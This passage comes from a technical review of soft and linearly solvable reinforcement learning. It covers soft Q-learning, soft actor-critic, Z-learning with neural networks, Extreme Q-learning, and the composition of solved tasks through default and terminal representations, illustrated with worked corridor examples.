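They were mainly interested in continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, where the sum becomes an integral. They estimated it by importance sampling, drawing actions from some density, averaging exp(Q/λ) divided by that density, and taking the logarithm. A uniform density works badly when there are many joints. The best density is the policy's own, because exp(Q/λ) divided by it is the same for every action. A single draw then gives the exact value, for the same reason that a single path sampled from the optimal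 controller gives z exactly.

Sampling from that policy is hard because its density can have any shape. Haarnoja and colleagues use Stein variational gradient descent to train a second network that turns random noise into actions. The method draws several actions for a state, moves each in the direction that raises Q, and pushes them apart so that they don't all collapse onto the best action.

In one test, a point had to reach one of four equally good goals. The policy trained with soft Q-learning went to all four, while the policy trained with DDPG, a standard method that learns one best action per state, went to only one. A simulated swimming snake earned a reward for speed in either direction and a larger one for crossing a finish line ahead of it. It learned to swim forward in all the soft Q-learning runs and 80% of the DDPG runs. In a maze with one blocked passage, all the soft Q-learning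 policies and 60% of the DDPG policies learned the open route.

### Soft actor-critic

The sampling network was the weak point. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, note that soft Q-learning converges only if the sampler is accurate, and that such methods generally did no better than DDPG when learning from scratch. Their own method avoids the integral. For any policy π, let

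V(x) = E[ Q(x,a) - λ log π(a|x) ],

where the average runs over actions drawn from π. This value never exceeds the log-sum-exp, and it equals the log-sum-exp when π is the softmax policy. The logarithm is now inside the average, so a single sampled action gives an unbiased estimate for a given Q.

The drawback is that V now describes the current policy, not the optimal one. In the traveller's example, the two routes cost 3 and 5, λ = 2, and there is a KL penalty for departing from equal probabilities. A policy that chooses at random has a cost of 4.00. One that takes the cheaper route 60% of the time has a cost of 3.84, and the softmax policy, which takes it 73% of the time, reaches the soft minimum of 3.76. Soft actor-critic has to approach this optimum by gradient steps instead of computing it in closed form, alternating between evaluating the policy and improving it, as policy iteration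 does.

Soft actor-critic improves the policy by looking for the member of a chosen family closest in KL divergence to exp(Q/λ) divided by its integral. The integral is intractable, but its logarithm only adds a constant to the divergence, so it drops out of the gradient. The family is usually Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation computed by a neural network. A single Gaussian cannot represent a policy that heads for four separate goals, so soft actor-critic gives up the multimodal policies that the 2017 method was built to learn.

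Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the exact procedure converges to the best policy in the chosen family when the number of actions is finite, but they can run it exactly only when the values and policy are stored in tables. The practical version, which uses neural networks for Q, V and the policy, outperformed earlier methods on a range of simulated robots and gave similar results across random seeds. It also scaled to a humanoid with 21 action dimensions, where DDPG typically struggles.

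A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), confirms that its formulation reduces to the ordinary control problem as the temperature goes to zero. This holds even when outcomes are uncertain, which was not true of sum-product message passing.

### Networks for the exponential

In *Deep Z-Learning*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Minnesota, Bittner (2018) tried to train a network to estimate z for Atari games. For every decision, the program tried each action in its own copy of the simulator. It then drew one of the resulting states from the estimated optimal law and took the action that led there. It stored the probability of each draw in the replay buffer and later used it to compute the importance weight for the target.

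Every run diverged. The experiments were also slow because the Atari simulator could not run the look-ahead copies in parallel. Bittner blames the implementation, specifically the activation functions, training settings and initial weights, rather than the theory, but still recommends working in log space from then on.

The stored weights may have contributed. In the corridor, the optimal law moves back from state 3 to state 2 with probability 0.035, so that step has an importance weight of about 14. This weight gives exactly the right target, 0.191, as long as the estimate of z(2) stays the same. If the network's estimate of z(2) doubles, the target from this step also doubles, to 0.38, while the correct target rises only to 0.197. Errors in the estimates for rarely visited states therefore reach the targets at full size.

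An earlier variant in the same thesis did train. It estimated z for pairs of states and actions, so it needed no look-ahead. After 200,000 iterations its average score was 10.6, compared with 8.8 for deep Q-learning, with standard deviations of about 4. Bittner dropped the variant after concluding that it was mathematically equivalent to soft Q-learning, which others had already tested more thoroughly. The two methods solve equivalent equations, but squared error in z and squared error in Q weight the states differently during training.

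EVAL, by Adamczyk and colleagues, returned to the exponential form and kept the equation linear. It uses average reward instead of discounting and assumes deterministic transitions, so the solution is the dominant eigenvector z(x,a) of the tilted matrix. The training target for z(x,a) is exp(r(x,a)/λ) times the average of z over the default policy's next actions, divided by an eigenvalue estimated from each batch. A network outputs z for every action, so EVAL can compute that average exactly and the target contains no sampling noise. An older copy of the network supplies the target, and the loss is the squared difference in z.

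The rest of the design follows deep Q-learning, with a few changes. The output layer uses the softplus function, log(1 + exp(y)), which is always positive. The simpler ReLU function, which can return exactly zero, did much worse on every task. Adamczyk and colleagues train two networks and take the larger estimate, whereas discounted methods usually take the smaller to counter overestimation. The larger estimate probably worked better because the equation for z has no maximum to inflate the estimates, and an estimate too close to zero causes a large error in log z.

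Over 20 random starts, EVAL generally earned higher rewards with less variation than deep Q-learning and soft Q-learning on three classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car out of a valley (MountainCar). The Acrobot task is easier than the one on which Zhong's methods failed, because the arm only has to swing its tip above a line, not balance there.

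The experimental settings qualify this success. In the control tasks, Adamczyk and colleagues fixed the average reward at zero instead of estimating it, which reduces the eigenvector equation to z = Mz. On Acrobot, where each step costs 1, the best temperature was 100. At that temperature, z falls only from 1 to about 0.007 over 500 steps, so the neglect of distant states is mild. The optimal policy at such a high temperature is close to random, but the test used the greedy action, which depends only on how the actions rank. The slow decay of z does not fully explain the success, since the best temperature on MountainCar was only 0.05.

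Adamczyk and colleagues use posterior policy iteration to solve the ordinary control problem without a tiny temperature λ. The method solves the KL-penalized problem at a moderate λ, makes the resulting policy the new default, and solves again. As the default approaches the optimal policy, the KL penalty shrinks to zero, and the exponentials stay in a manageable range.

They trained this version on CartPole for 5,000 steps, with episodes of at most 500 steps, and then let it run for up to 100,000 steps. It always reached the 100,000-step limit, while soft Q-learning rarely did. Discounting may explain part of the difference, because soft Q-learning used γ = 0.98, which gives almost no weight to events a few hundred steps away.

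In preliminary runs, EVAL also found the optimal policy in some Atari games, but it needs further tuning to become stable and to learn from less data. Adamczyk and colleagues leave random outcomes to future work, and the iterative correction for them would require a model of the dynamics.

### Exploration without rollouts

A related method from the same group uses the eigenvectors for exploration. An agent with no rewards might try to spread its time as evenly as possible over all state-action pairs by maximising the entropy of its long-run visits. The usual approach runs the current policy, estimates how often it visits each pair, rewards the rarely visited ones and repeats. These runs, called rollouts, require a lot of sampling, and the policy tends to oscillate between neglected regions.

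Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, observe that the tilted matrix already contains the visit frequencies. Besides z it has a second eigenvector, corresponding to the forward messages in the inference picture, and the product of the two is the long-run frequency of each pair under the optimal policy. They set the reward to minus the logarithm of that product, so the reward now depends on the solution. Eliminating the second eigenvector leaves, at λ = 1,

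z(x,a)² = [ Σ P(x',a'|x,a) z(x',a') ] / [ Σ P(x,a|y,b) / z(y,b) ],

where P gives the transition probabilities under the default policy. The upper sum runs over the pairs that can follow (x,a), and the lower sum runs over the pairs (y,b) that can precede it.

This equation contains no maximum and the eigenvalue has cancelled, but it is nonlinear because the reward depends on z. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that repeated substitution converges at any temperature up to 1. Posterior policy iteration then removes the remaining KL penalty. On a grid world with a cliff that sends the agent back to the start, the method found a policy with higher entropy than rollout-based methods did, and in fewer iterations.

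The test used a table, deterministic moves and a known transition matrix. Nobody has yet built a version with neural networks, which would also have to learn which pairs can precede each pair.

### Z-learning in disguise

Another line of work stores V in log space but recovers the log-sum-exp from single samples. Squared error cannot do this, as the corridor showed, but a different loss can. For samples x and an estimate h, Garg and colleagues minimise

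E[ exp((x-h)/λ) - (x-h)/λ - 1 ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives E[exp((x-h)/λ)] = 1, so h = λ log E[exp(x/λ)], which is the log-sum-exp. For the two targets at state 3 of the corridor, minimizing this loss gives a cost of 1.66, while minimizing squared error gives 2.65.

The method is called Gumbel regression, after the distribution that describes the largest of many independent draws. Minimising the loss gives the maximum-likelihood fit when errors follow a mirrored Gumbel distribution. Garg and colleagues argue that repeated maximisation gives the errors in Q-learning a Gumbel shape. They found that a Gumbel distribution fitted the errors better than a normal distribution on two simulated robots and worse on a third, a one-legged hopper.

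The loss is also equivalent to Z-learning for small step sizes. At λ = 1, a gradient step of size η on one sample changes h by η(exp(x-h) - 1). Z-learning changes z by η(exp(x) - z), which changes log z by the same amount to first order in η. Dividing the squared error in z by z², with the divisor held constant, also produces this gradient. Gumbel regression therefore corrects the neglect of distant states but still averages exponentials.

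Extreme Q-learning uses the Gumbel loss for V and ordinary squared error for Q, so it takes an exponential average over actions and an ordinary average over chance outcomes. It is most useful in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. A method that evaluates actions missing from the data can badly overrate them, and the agent cannot try them to correct the error. The Gumbel loss needs only the recorded actions, and the behaviour that produced the data becomes the default policy.

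A target 7λ above the current estimate produces a gradient about 1,100 times as large as a target far below it. One outlier can therefore raise the estimate sharply, and it comes back down slowly. To reduce this instability, Garg and colleagues limit the size of the exponent, divide the loss by the largest exponential in each batch, use larger batches and sometimes add layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. In their code, a sample beyond the limit has no effect on the gradient, so the update ignores the actions that most exceed the current estimate. Even so, about one in six online runs on the Hopper and Quadruped robots became unstable after some 100,000 gradient steps, and they restarted those runs.

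In *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion*, Omura, Osa and colleagues (2024) replace the exponential in the Gumbel loss with the first terms of its power series. Keeping terms up to the square gives squared error, and adding more terms brings the result closer to the Gumbel loss. They compared the two methods without restarts on five simulated control tasks. The table gives average scores, with the series stopped at the eighth power.

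| Temperature λ | Extreme Q-learning | Truncated series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.9 | 648.0 |
| 0.5 | 319.2 | 634.8 |
| 1 | 432.1 | 669.9 |
| 2 | 474.1 | 643.3 |
| 5 | 638.7 | 674.7 |

The exponential loss fails at low temperatures, where the log-sum-exp is closest to the ordinary maximum, and the truncated one hardly notices the temperature.

Omura and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and optimality, which the corridor illustrates. With targets of 1 and 4.31 at λ = 1, stopping the series at the fourth power gives 2.01 and at the eighth 1.68, close to the exact soft minimum of 1.66. At λ = 0.1, the exact value is 1.07, but the eighth-power loss gives 2.55, close to the plain average of 2.65. At low temperatures, truncating the series therefore adds stability but loses most of the optimisation over actions. The online agents can still improve because their default is their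 own latest policy, which a separate step moves towards better actions.

Extreme Q-learning's offline results depend on whether researchers report the best score reached during training or the final one. On three tasks in which a robot arm works in a simulated kitchen, Garg and colleagues reported scores of 72.5, 73.8 and 54.6 for one common set of training settings, compared with 62.5, 46.3 and 51.0 for implicit Q-learning, a leading earlier method. According to Omura and colleagues, the Extreme Q-learning figures were the best scores reached during training. The final scores they quote are 56.7, 48.6 and 40.4, which are below implicit Q-learning on the first and third tasks. On one maze task, Extreme Q-learning's score falls from 67.8 to 0, while the truncated series scored 52.2 and implicit Q-learning 70.0.

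### Whether the exponential is to blame

Bittner's explanation that the implementation caused the trouble has some support. His simpler variant trained successfully, and EVAL shows that a network can learn z on small problems. The squared loss makes the network neglect distant states, and a different loss removes this problem.

Extreme Q-learning is the strongest evidence against that explanation. It stores V in log space, which avoids both underflow and neglected states, but it still diverges at low temperatures. It diverges because the relative variance of an exponential grows very rapidly once the spread of the sampled values exceeds the temperature, which is also why path sampling needs so many samples. Only more samples, a higher temperature or a bias such as truncation will reduce this noise, so changing the activation function or initial weights does not help.

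That instability arises only with sampling noise, and EVAL's targets have none because the program sums over all actions and every outcome is certain. The remaining difficulty is the range of z, which posterior policy iteration keeps small. Networks for z may well work, then, on larger deterministic problems with few actions.

It is less clear what they would gain. A clean test would train one network on z and another on log z with everything else equal. EVAL's comparison with soft Q-learning comes closest, but the two methods also differ in discounting, training settings and how they combine their two networks. Adamczyk and colleagues point out that the logarithm of EVAL's equation resembles the soft Q-learning update, without a discount factor and with the average reward subtracted at each step. In this form the program can compute the sum over actions just as exactly, and the range of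 z no longer matters.

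## Reusing solved tasks, 2009 to 2026

A network trained on z may gain little on a single task, but the linear Bellman equation also helps across several tasks because its solutions add. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), Todorov proved that if a new task differs from solved ones only in the final costs at its exits, a weighted sum of the old solutions can solve it without further planning.

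### Why solutions add

Take several tasks with the same state costs q and the same passive dynamics p, at λ = 1. Task k has its own final costs f_k, so its desirability at exit g is z_k(g) = exp(-f_k(g)). Suppose the exit values of a new task are a weighted sum of the old ones, z(g) = Σ w_k z_k(g). Then at every state that is not an exit,

Σ w_k z_k(x) = Σ w_k exp(-q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z_k(x')
= exp(-q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) [ Σ w_k z_k(x') ].

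The weighted sum therefore satisfies the linear Bellman equation and has the right values at the exits. The equation has only one solution, so the sum is that solution.

Adding a second exit at the left end of the three-state corridor gives a numerical example. A step left from state 1 now leaves the corridor. One old task allows only the right exit and the other only the left, each with no final cost. The new task allows both exits, with a final cost of 2 for the left one. The weights are 1 for the right exit and exp(-2) ≈ 0.135 for the left.

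| State | z, right exit only | z, left exit only | z, new task | Cost-to-go, new task | Chance of leaving by the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.1906 | 0.0325 | 3.43 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.0363 | 0.0363 | 0.0412 | 3.19 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.1906 | 0.0067 | 0.1915 | 1.65 | 0.5% |

Todorov shows that the optimal policies combine too. The new control law is a mixture of the old ones, with weight w_k z_k(x) / z(x) on law k at state x. In this example, that weight is also the probability that the agent leaves by exit k. At state 1, the law for the right exit always moves right, and the law for the left exit moves right 3.5% of the time. Weighting them 21% and 79% gives a 23% chance of moving right.

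The second line of the proof moves exp(-q(x)) and p(x'|x) outside the sum over tasks, which is possible only if all the tasks share them. If the cost of state 2 were 2 instead of 1, the right-exit value at state 1 would fall from 0.0067 to 0.0023. Changing the weights could not correct for this, because the exit values already fix them.

Ordinary MDPs with deterministic actions allow a similar reuse. The cost-to-go from a state is the minimum, over all exits, of the cost of reaching the exit plus its final cost. A table of the costs of reaching each exit therefore works for any final costs. The LMDP's weighted sum is a soft version of this minimum.

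The rule of taking the smaller of the two old values fails when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can stop at a cost of 4, or toss a fair coin that leads to exit A or exit B. If A costs 0 and B costs 10, the toss costs 5 on average, so the agent stops at a cost of 4. It does the same if the two exit costs are swapped. If both exits cost 0, the rule still gives 4, but the true cost is 0. An LMDP avoids this problem only because its agent can bias the coin, so composition is subject to the same realisability condition as the linear equation.

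### Choosing the tasks to solve

Todorov's theorem does not specify which tasks to solve in advance. For linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, each solution is a formula and needs no table. A weighted sum of these solutions can solve tasks whose final costs are not quadratic. In one example on a line, Todorov combined seven quadratic costs, centred at intervals of 0.5, into a flat region of low cost. The resulting controller pushes the state into that region and then does nothing. The number of stored values grows only with the square of the number of state variables, but the dynamics must be linear.

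For other problems he looked for a small set of solutions that could approximate all the rest. His test problem was a disk that the agent must leave in a given direction, with 24,520 inner states and 4,163 exits. Storing a solution for every exit would take 102 million numbers. Singular value decomposition, which finds the best approximation to a matrix for a given number of components, reduced the set to 70 or even 40 solutions that worked well over most of the disk. Near the edge the weighted sum was sometimes negative, which left the cost-to-go undefined. Approximating z with basis functions has the same problem.

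Todorov's largest example was a preliminary two-joint model of a human arm. Its grid had about 20 million states, but each state led to only about 50 others, so the iterative solver finished in under two minutes. Mixing the solutions for two targets gave a controller that chose between the targets during the movement and could switch if something pushed the hand off course.

### Large tasks from small ones

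Composition also lets a designer build a large task out of small ones. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Anders Jonsson and Vicenç Gómez, 2016) adapts MAXQ, an established way of breaking an MDP into a hierarchy of subtasks. Each subtask is its own LMDP, and its cost-to-go becomes the cost of one long transition in the task above it. If a subtask has several exits, the method solves one copy per exit, with a penalty on the other exits, and combines the solutions with equal weights. Every observed step updates all the subtasks, not just the one the agent is carrying out.

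They tested the method on a taxi that must find a passenger and deliver them to one of four locations. They describe the map as a 15-by-15 grid, but the sizes they give, 625 states for navigation and 3,125 for the whole task, fit a 25-by-25 grid. Z-learning with importance weights learned the navigation subtasks faster than Q-learning, even when only Q-learning shared its steps among subtasks. Its advantage on the full task was smaller. In a warehouse problem with about 75,000 states, Z-learning converged to a good delivery rate sooner than Q-learning, but its policy was not optimal.

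Some error arises because each subtask's cost includes its own KL penalties, which the parent task then adds to its total. Lowering λ shrinks this error but widens the range of z. On 50-by-50 grids, the convergence test already needed a threshold of about 10⁻³⁰⁰, close to the limit of double precision.

Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2017), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Multitask LMDPs*, run subtasks in parallel instead of one after another. At each step the agent follows a blend of learned tasks, so the designer doesn't have to list every combination of simultaneous actions. These blends can be stacked in layers. According to Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2022), in *Globally Optimal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, this requires many extra exit states, adds costs, and does not guarantee a globally optimal policy.

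Infante and colleagues do guarantee one, under mild assumptions. They divide the state space into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and solve one base task for each exit of a room. In a base task, z is 1 at one exit and 0 at the others, as in the two old tasks above. Suppose a long corridor consists of three-state rooms like the one in the table. The exits of each room are the nearest states of its neighbours, so the last state of a room satisfies

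z(last) = 0.1906 × z(first state of the next room) + 0.0067 × z(last state of the previous room).

These equations link only the exit states, and the same six numbers apply to every room. When a room lacks an exit that others have, setting z to 0 there disables that exit. The agent uses the combined z to choose single steps rather than subtasks, which is why the policy can be globally optimal.

The memory saving depends on how many rooms are identical. Four identical 25-state rooms need 134 stored values in total, more than the 100 in a plain table, but a hundred such rooms need 486 instead of 2,500. Each new room shape needs its own base tasks. On two standard test problems, the method needed less experience than a learner without a hierarchy, as long as there were fewer exits than states.

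Infante, Jonsson and Gómez (2024), in *Hierarchical Average-Reward Linearly-solvable Markov Decision Processes*, extend the method to tasks that run forever. The equation for every room then contains q - c instead of q, where c is the average cost per step. The value of c is unknown at the start, so the program has to solve the base tasks again each time its estimate of c changes. The paper proves that both the version based on eigenvectors and a non-hierarchical learning rule that stores v instead of z converge. In its experiments, the hierarchical method outperformed non-hierarchical learning by one or several orders of magnitude.

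Solved tasks can also be reused in sequence. In *Jump Operator Planning*, Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020) consider lists of errands with rules about their order, such as fetching an axe before chopping wood. They compute one shortest-path policy for each place, record where each policy ends, and solve a smaller LMDP that chooses the next errand. A checklist of 10 errands has 1,024 possible states, which on a map of 2,500 positions gives 2.56 million combinations of checklist and position. The smaller problem includes only the 10 positions where errands happen, which leaves 10,240 combinations. The place-to-place policies can be reused when the errands change. The number of checklist states still doubles with each added errand, and the equation is linear only if the outcome of every move is certain.

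### A map for any final costs

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, by the neuroscientists Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw, uses the same linearity to model planning in the brain. Piray and Daw store a matrix called the default representation. With T again the block of M that links non-exit states, and E the diagonal matrix of the factors exp(-q/λ), it is

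D = (I - T)⁻¹ E.

The entry D(x,x') considers every passive path from x to x' and adds up the path's probability times exp(-its cost/λ). The solution for any final costs f is then

z(x) = Σ D(x,x') Σ p(g|x') exp(-f(g)/λ),

where the first sum runs over states x' and the second over exits g. In the corridor D(1,3) is 0.0134. A passive step from state 3 reaches the right exit half the time, which gives the 0.0067 in the table.

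If food moved from one end of a maze to the other, an animal with such a map could find the new values with one matrix multiplication, without searching over routes. An older proposal, the successor representation, counts how often the animal will visit each state in future, discounting later visits. Those counts are specific to one policy, so after the food moves they give the value of continuing the old behaviour. In the new corridor task, the expected cost of a random walk from state 1 is 4.5, while D gives the optimal cost of 3.43.

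D depends on the default policy and not on the current goal, so it stays the same when goals move. Piray and Daw connect this stability with the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation, whose cells respond at regularly spaced locations. Reusing D biases the agent towards the default policy, and they relate this bias to habits and to the effort of cognitive control. In the corridor, for example, either exit from state 1 has a total cost of 3, counting steps and final cost, but the agent leaves by the left 79% of the time because a random walk is more likely to go that way.

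The matrix has one row and one column for every state, so the 10,201-state grid for the car on a hill would need 104 million numbers, and a million states would need 8 terabytes in double precision. When the costs or passive dynamics of a few states change, a standard formula, the Woodbury identity, can correct D without a full recalculation, but only if D is stored as a table.

### Learning the map from experience

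Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, provide a learning rule for D that works when costs vary between states. After a passive step from x to x' at cost q, it updates the whole row for x:

D(x,j) ← (1 - η) D(x,j) + η exp(-q/λ) [ 1(x = j) + D(x',j) ],

where 1(x = j) is 1 if x and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. If every step costs the same, D and the successor representation have the same eigenvectors, so the default representation can offer something new only when costs vary.

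Tse and colleagues compared the successor representation with D in small grid worlds where a normal step costs 1, some squares cost 20, and the shortest path to the goal crosses the high-cost squares. They gave a Q-learning agent extra rewards based on the top eigenvector of one matrix or the other. Rewards from the successor representation led the agent along the shortest path, while rewards from D led it around the high-cost squares. Without those squares, the two kinds of reward worked about equally well.

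They also used D to find multi-step actions for exploration. An agent with these actions visited slightly fewer states than one guided by the successor representation but collected much more reward.

Tse and colleagues tested transfer on a task with four goals whose rewards changed at random. They derived a smaller object for this, default features, which describes each exit by a few numbers and spreads them back through the state space. After 100,000 steps of default behaviour, the agent could compute the best policy for any new set of goal rewards. A method based on the successor representation, with up to eight stored policies, did less well. However, Tse and colleagues note that it also works when rewards change away from the goals, which their method cannot handle.

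The terminal representation of Esterhuysen and Jonsson keeps one column per exit. Let B be the block of M that leads from the other states to the exits. Then

H = (I - T)⁻¹ B,

and z at the non-exit states is H times the vector of exit values. The columns of H are the solved tasks of the composition rule, 0.0067, 0.0363 and 0.1906 for the right exit of the corridor. With 10,000 states and four exits, H has 40,000 entries and D has 100 million.

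The learning rule is Z-learning for all the exits at once:

H(x,g) ← (1 - η) H(x,g) + η exp(-q/λ) H(x',g),

where H(g,g) is 1 at exit g itself and 0 at the others. Esterhuysen and Jonsson prove that this converges under the usual conditions on the step sizes. They acknowledge that H is the special case of default features in which each exit has its own feature. It is also the matrix that Todorov approximated with 70 components in 2009, so the new contributions are mainly the analysis and the uses of its columns.

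These uses mostly follow the 2025 tests. Using the columns of H in place of eigenvectors avoids computing the eigenvectors. In a four-room grid, extra rewards based on H worked as well as those based on D, and H matched default features on the transfer test. The original test of multi-step actions had no exits, so Esterhuysen and Jonsson had to turn its four goals into exits to use H.

Both papers also report results on two small exploration problems, RiverSwim (six states) and SixArms (seven states). The agent learns with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, and gets a bonus based on the size of a row of each matrix. The table gives total reward in thousands.

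| Source of the bonus | RiverSwim, 2025 | RiverSwim, 2026 | SixArms, 2025 | SixArms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 23 | 265 | 276 |
| Successor representation | 1,206 | 98 | 1,066 | 678 |
| Default representation | 2,964 | 2,933 | 3,518 | 3,127 |
| Terminal representation | – | 2,906 | – | 2,443 |

The terminal representation matches the default one on RiverSwim but scores about a fifth lower on SixArms, a gap well outside the margins of error. The successor representation's RiverSwim score differs twelvefold between the two papers, even though both took its settings from the same earlier work, but the default representation clearly beats it there in both. The 2025 SixArms scores are very uncertain, and the default representation's margin of error, 4,571, is larger than its score.

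### Beyond small tables

Todorov's arm, with 20 million states, is still the largest of these examples of composition, but it was a preliminary result from 2009 that relied on a known model and a table. The warehouse problem had 75,000 states. The examples from Tse and colleagues and from Esterhuysen and Jonsson were grid worlds and the two tiny exploration problems, and Esterhuysen and Jonsson ran all of theirs on a laptop.

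Neither paper trained a neural network. Default features have a form that a network could learn, but the 2025 experiments used tables, with one feature per exit in the transfer test. Esterhuysen and Jonsson prove that H is well defined when the states are continuous and the number of exits is finite. They suggest a network that takes a state and outputs one number per exit, but leave it to future work.

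Numerical range was already a problem at this scale. Tse and colleagues needed a high-precision arithmetic library, which slowed their program. The problems disappeared after they also raised λ from 1 to 1.3.

Reuse also requires more accuracy than solving a single task. Suppose a learned H has 0.0117 instead of 0.0067 for the right exit at state 1 of the corridor. If the left exit costs 2, the error changes the cost-to-go by 0.14, because most of z comes from the left exit. If the left exit costs 20, the same error changes it by 0.56. A designer who doesn't know which exits later tasks will favour therefore needs a small relative error in every entry of H, including the tiny entries for states far from each exit. Training a network on squared error gives those entries little weight.
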